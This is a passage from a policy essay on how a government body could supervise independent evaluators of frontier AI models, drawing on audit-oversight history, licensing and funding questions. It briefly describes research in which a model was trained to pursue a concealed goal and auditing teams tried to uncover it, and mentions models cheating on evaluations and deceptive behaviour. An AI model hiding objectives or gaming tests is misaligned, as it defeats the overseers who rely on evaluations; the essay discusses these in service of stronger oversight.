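Supervision also reduced the number of auditors. More than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, according to Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox's *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011). They found that the departing firms tended to be of lower quality, so investors probably gained. AI has only a few dozen evaluators, and strict licensing could remove some that nobody could quickly replace.

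The new board was also captured. Some of its staff leaked its list of planned inspections to the accounting firm KPMG, which had hired several of their former colleagues. KPMG reworked some of the audit files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. An AI regulator that repeats an IVO's tests would also have to keep secret which tests it plans to repeat, even though it and the IVO would recruit from the same small group of specialists.

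### What the supervisor has to be able to do

The accounting board improves audits without auditing any companies, so a supervisor does not need to repeat all the work, but it does need staff who can recognise a bad test from the evaluator's records. Accounting inspectors can compare an audit with detailed standards that change slowly. An inspector of AI evaluations would have to decide, for example, whether an evaluator had properly handled cheating by a model, when METR sees no clearly right way to score it. Making that judgment takes roughly the same skill as running the test.

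Supervisors also learn little about evaluators from real-world failures. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act because the government could revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". This works when failures are frequent and visible, but the bill is about incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such disasters should be rare even if evaluators are careless, so a poor IVO could go years without one.

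A better check would be to give IVOs a model with a hidden flaw that the supervisor knows about and see who finds it. American medical laboratories already have to pass comparable tests with samples whose contents the examiner knows. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic showed that the method can work for AI. They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had only black-box access, failed. A supervisor could use such exercises to compare IVOs and learn how much access they need, but it would need staff who can build the flawed models.

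CAISI has some of these skills, since it has tested frontier models itself, but its appropriation is only $10 million a year. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for three years. It would also have authorised fees from IVOs and large developers, and pay for experts above the normal government scale. Fees would make the office less dependent on Congress, but they should not be tied to how many models IVOs approve, because the supervisor would then gain from lenient evaluators.

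The July FRONTIER Act gave the job to the new Under Secretary instead. That official would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing rules for IVOs, and the criteria for deciding when a changed model needs a new assessment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing so little to establish the Under Secretary's office. California has given its IVO programme to an agency that usually runs the state government's technology, purchasing and personnel. The agency can consult experts but has no record of testing frontier models.

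An agency that cannot test models would be a poor supervisor because it would have to take the technical findings on trust. It could still check qualifications, conflicts of interest and deadlines, which would improve on the White House accord. An agency with a modest team that can repeat a sample of tests, read unredacted records and run its own exercises could do much better. The team could be far smaller than the private field, as long as the evaluators do not know which of their tests it will repeat.

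The power to revoke a licence also depends on having someone else who can do the work. If only two organisations can test for deceptive behaviour, a regulator will hesitate to suspend either of them, and both will know it. Paying to train new evaluators might strengthen supervision more than raising fines would. Licensing gives officials power over evaluators they dislike. The White House stopped CAISI from publishing, so evaluators have reason to want written grounds for revocation and a right of appeal to a court.
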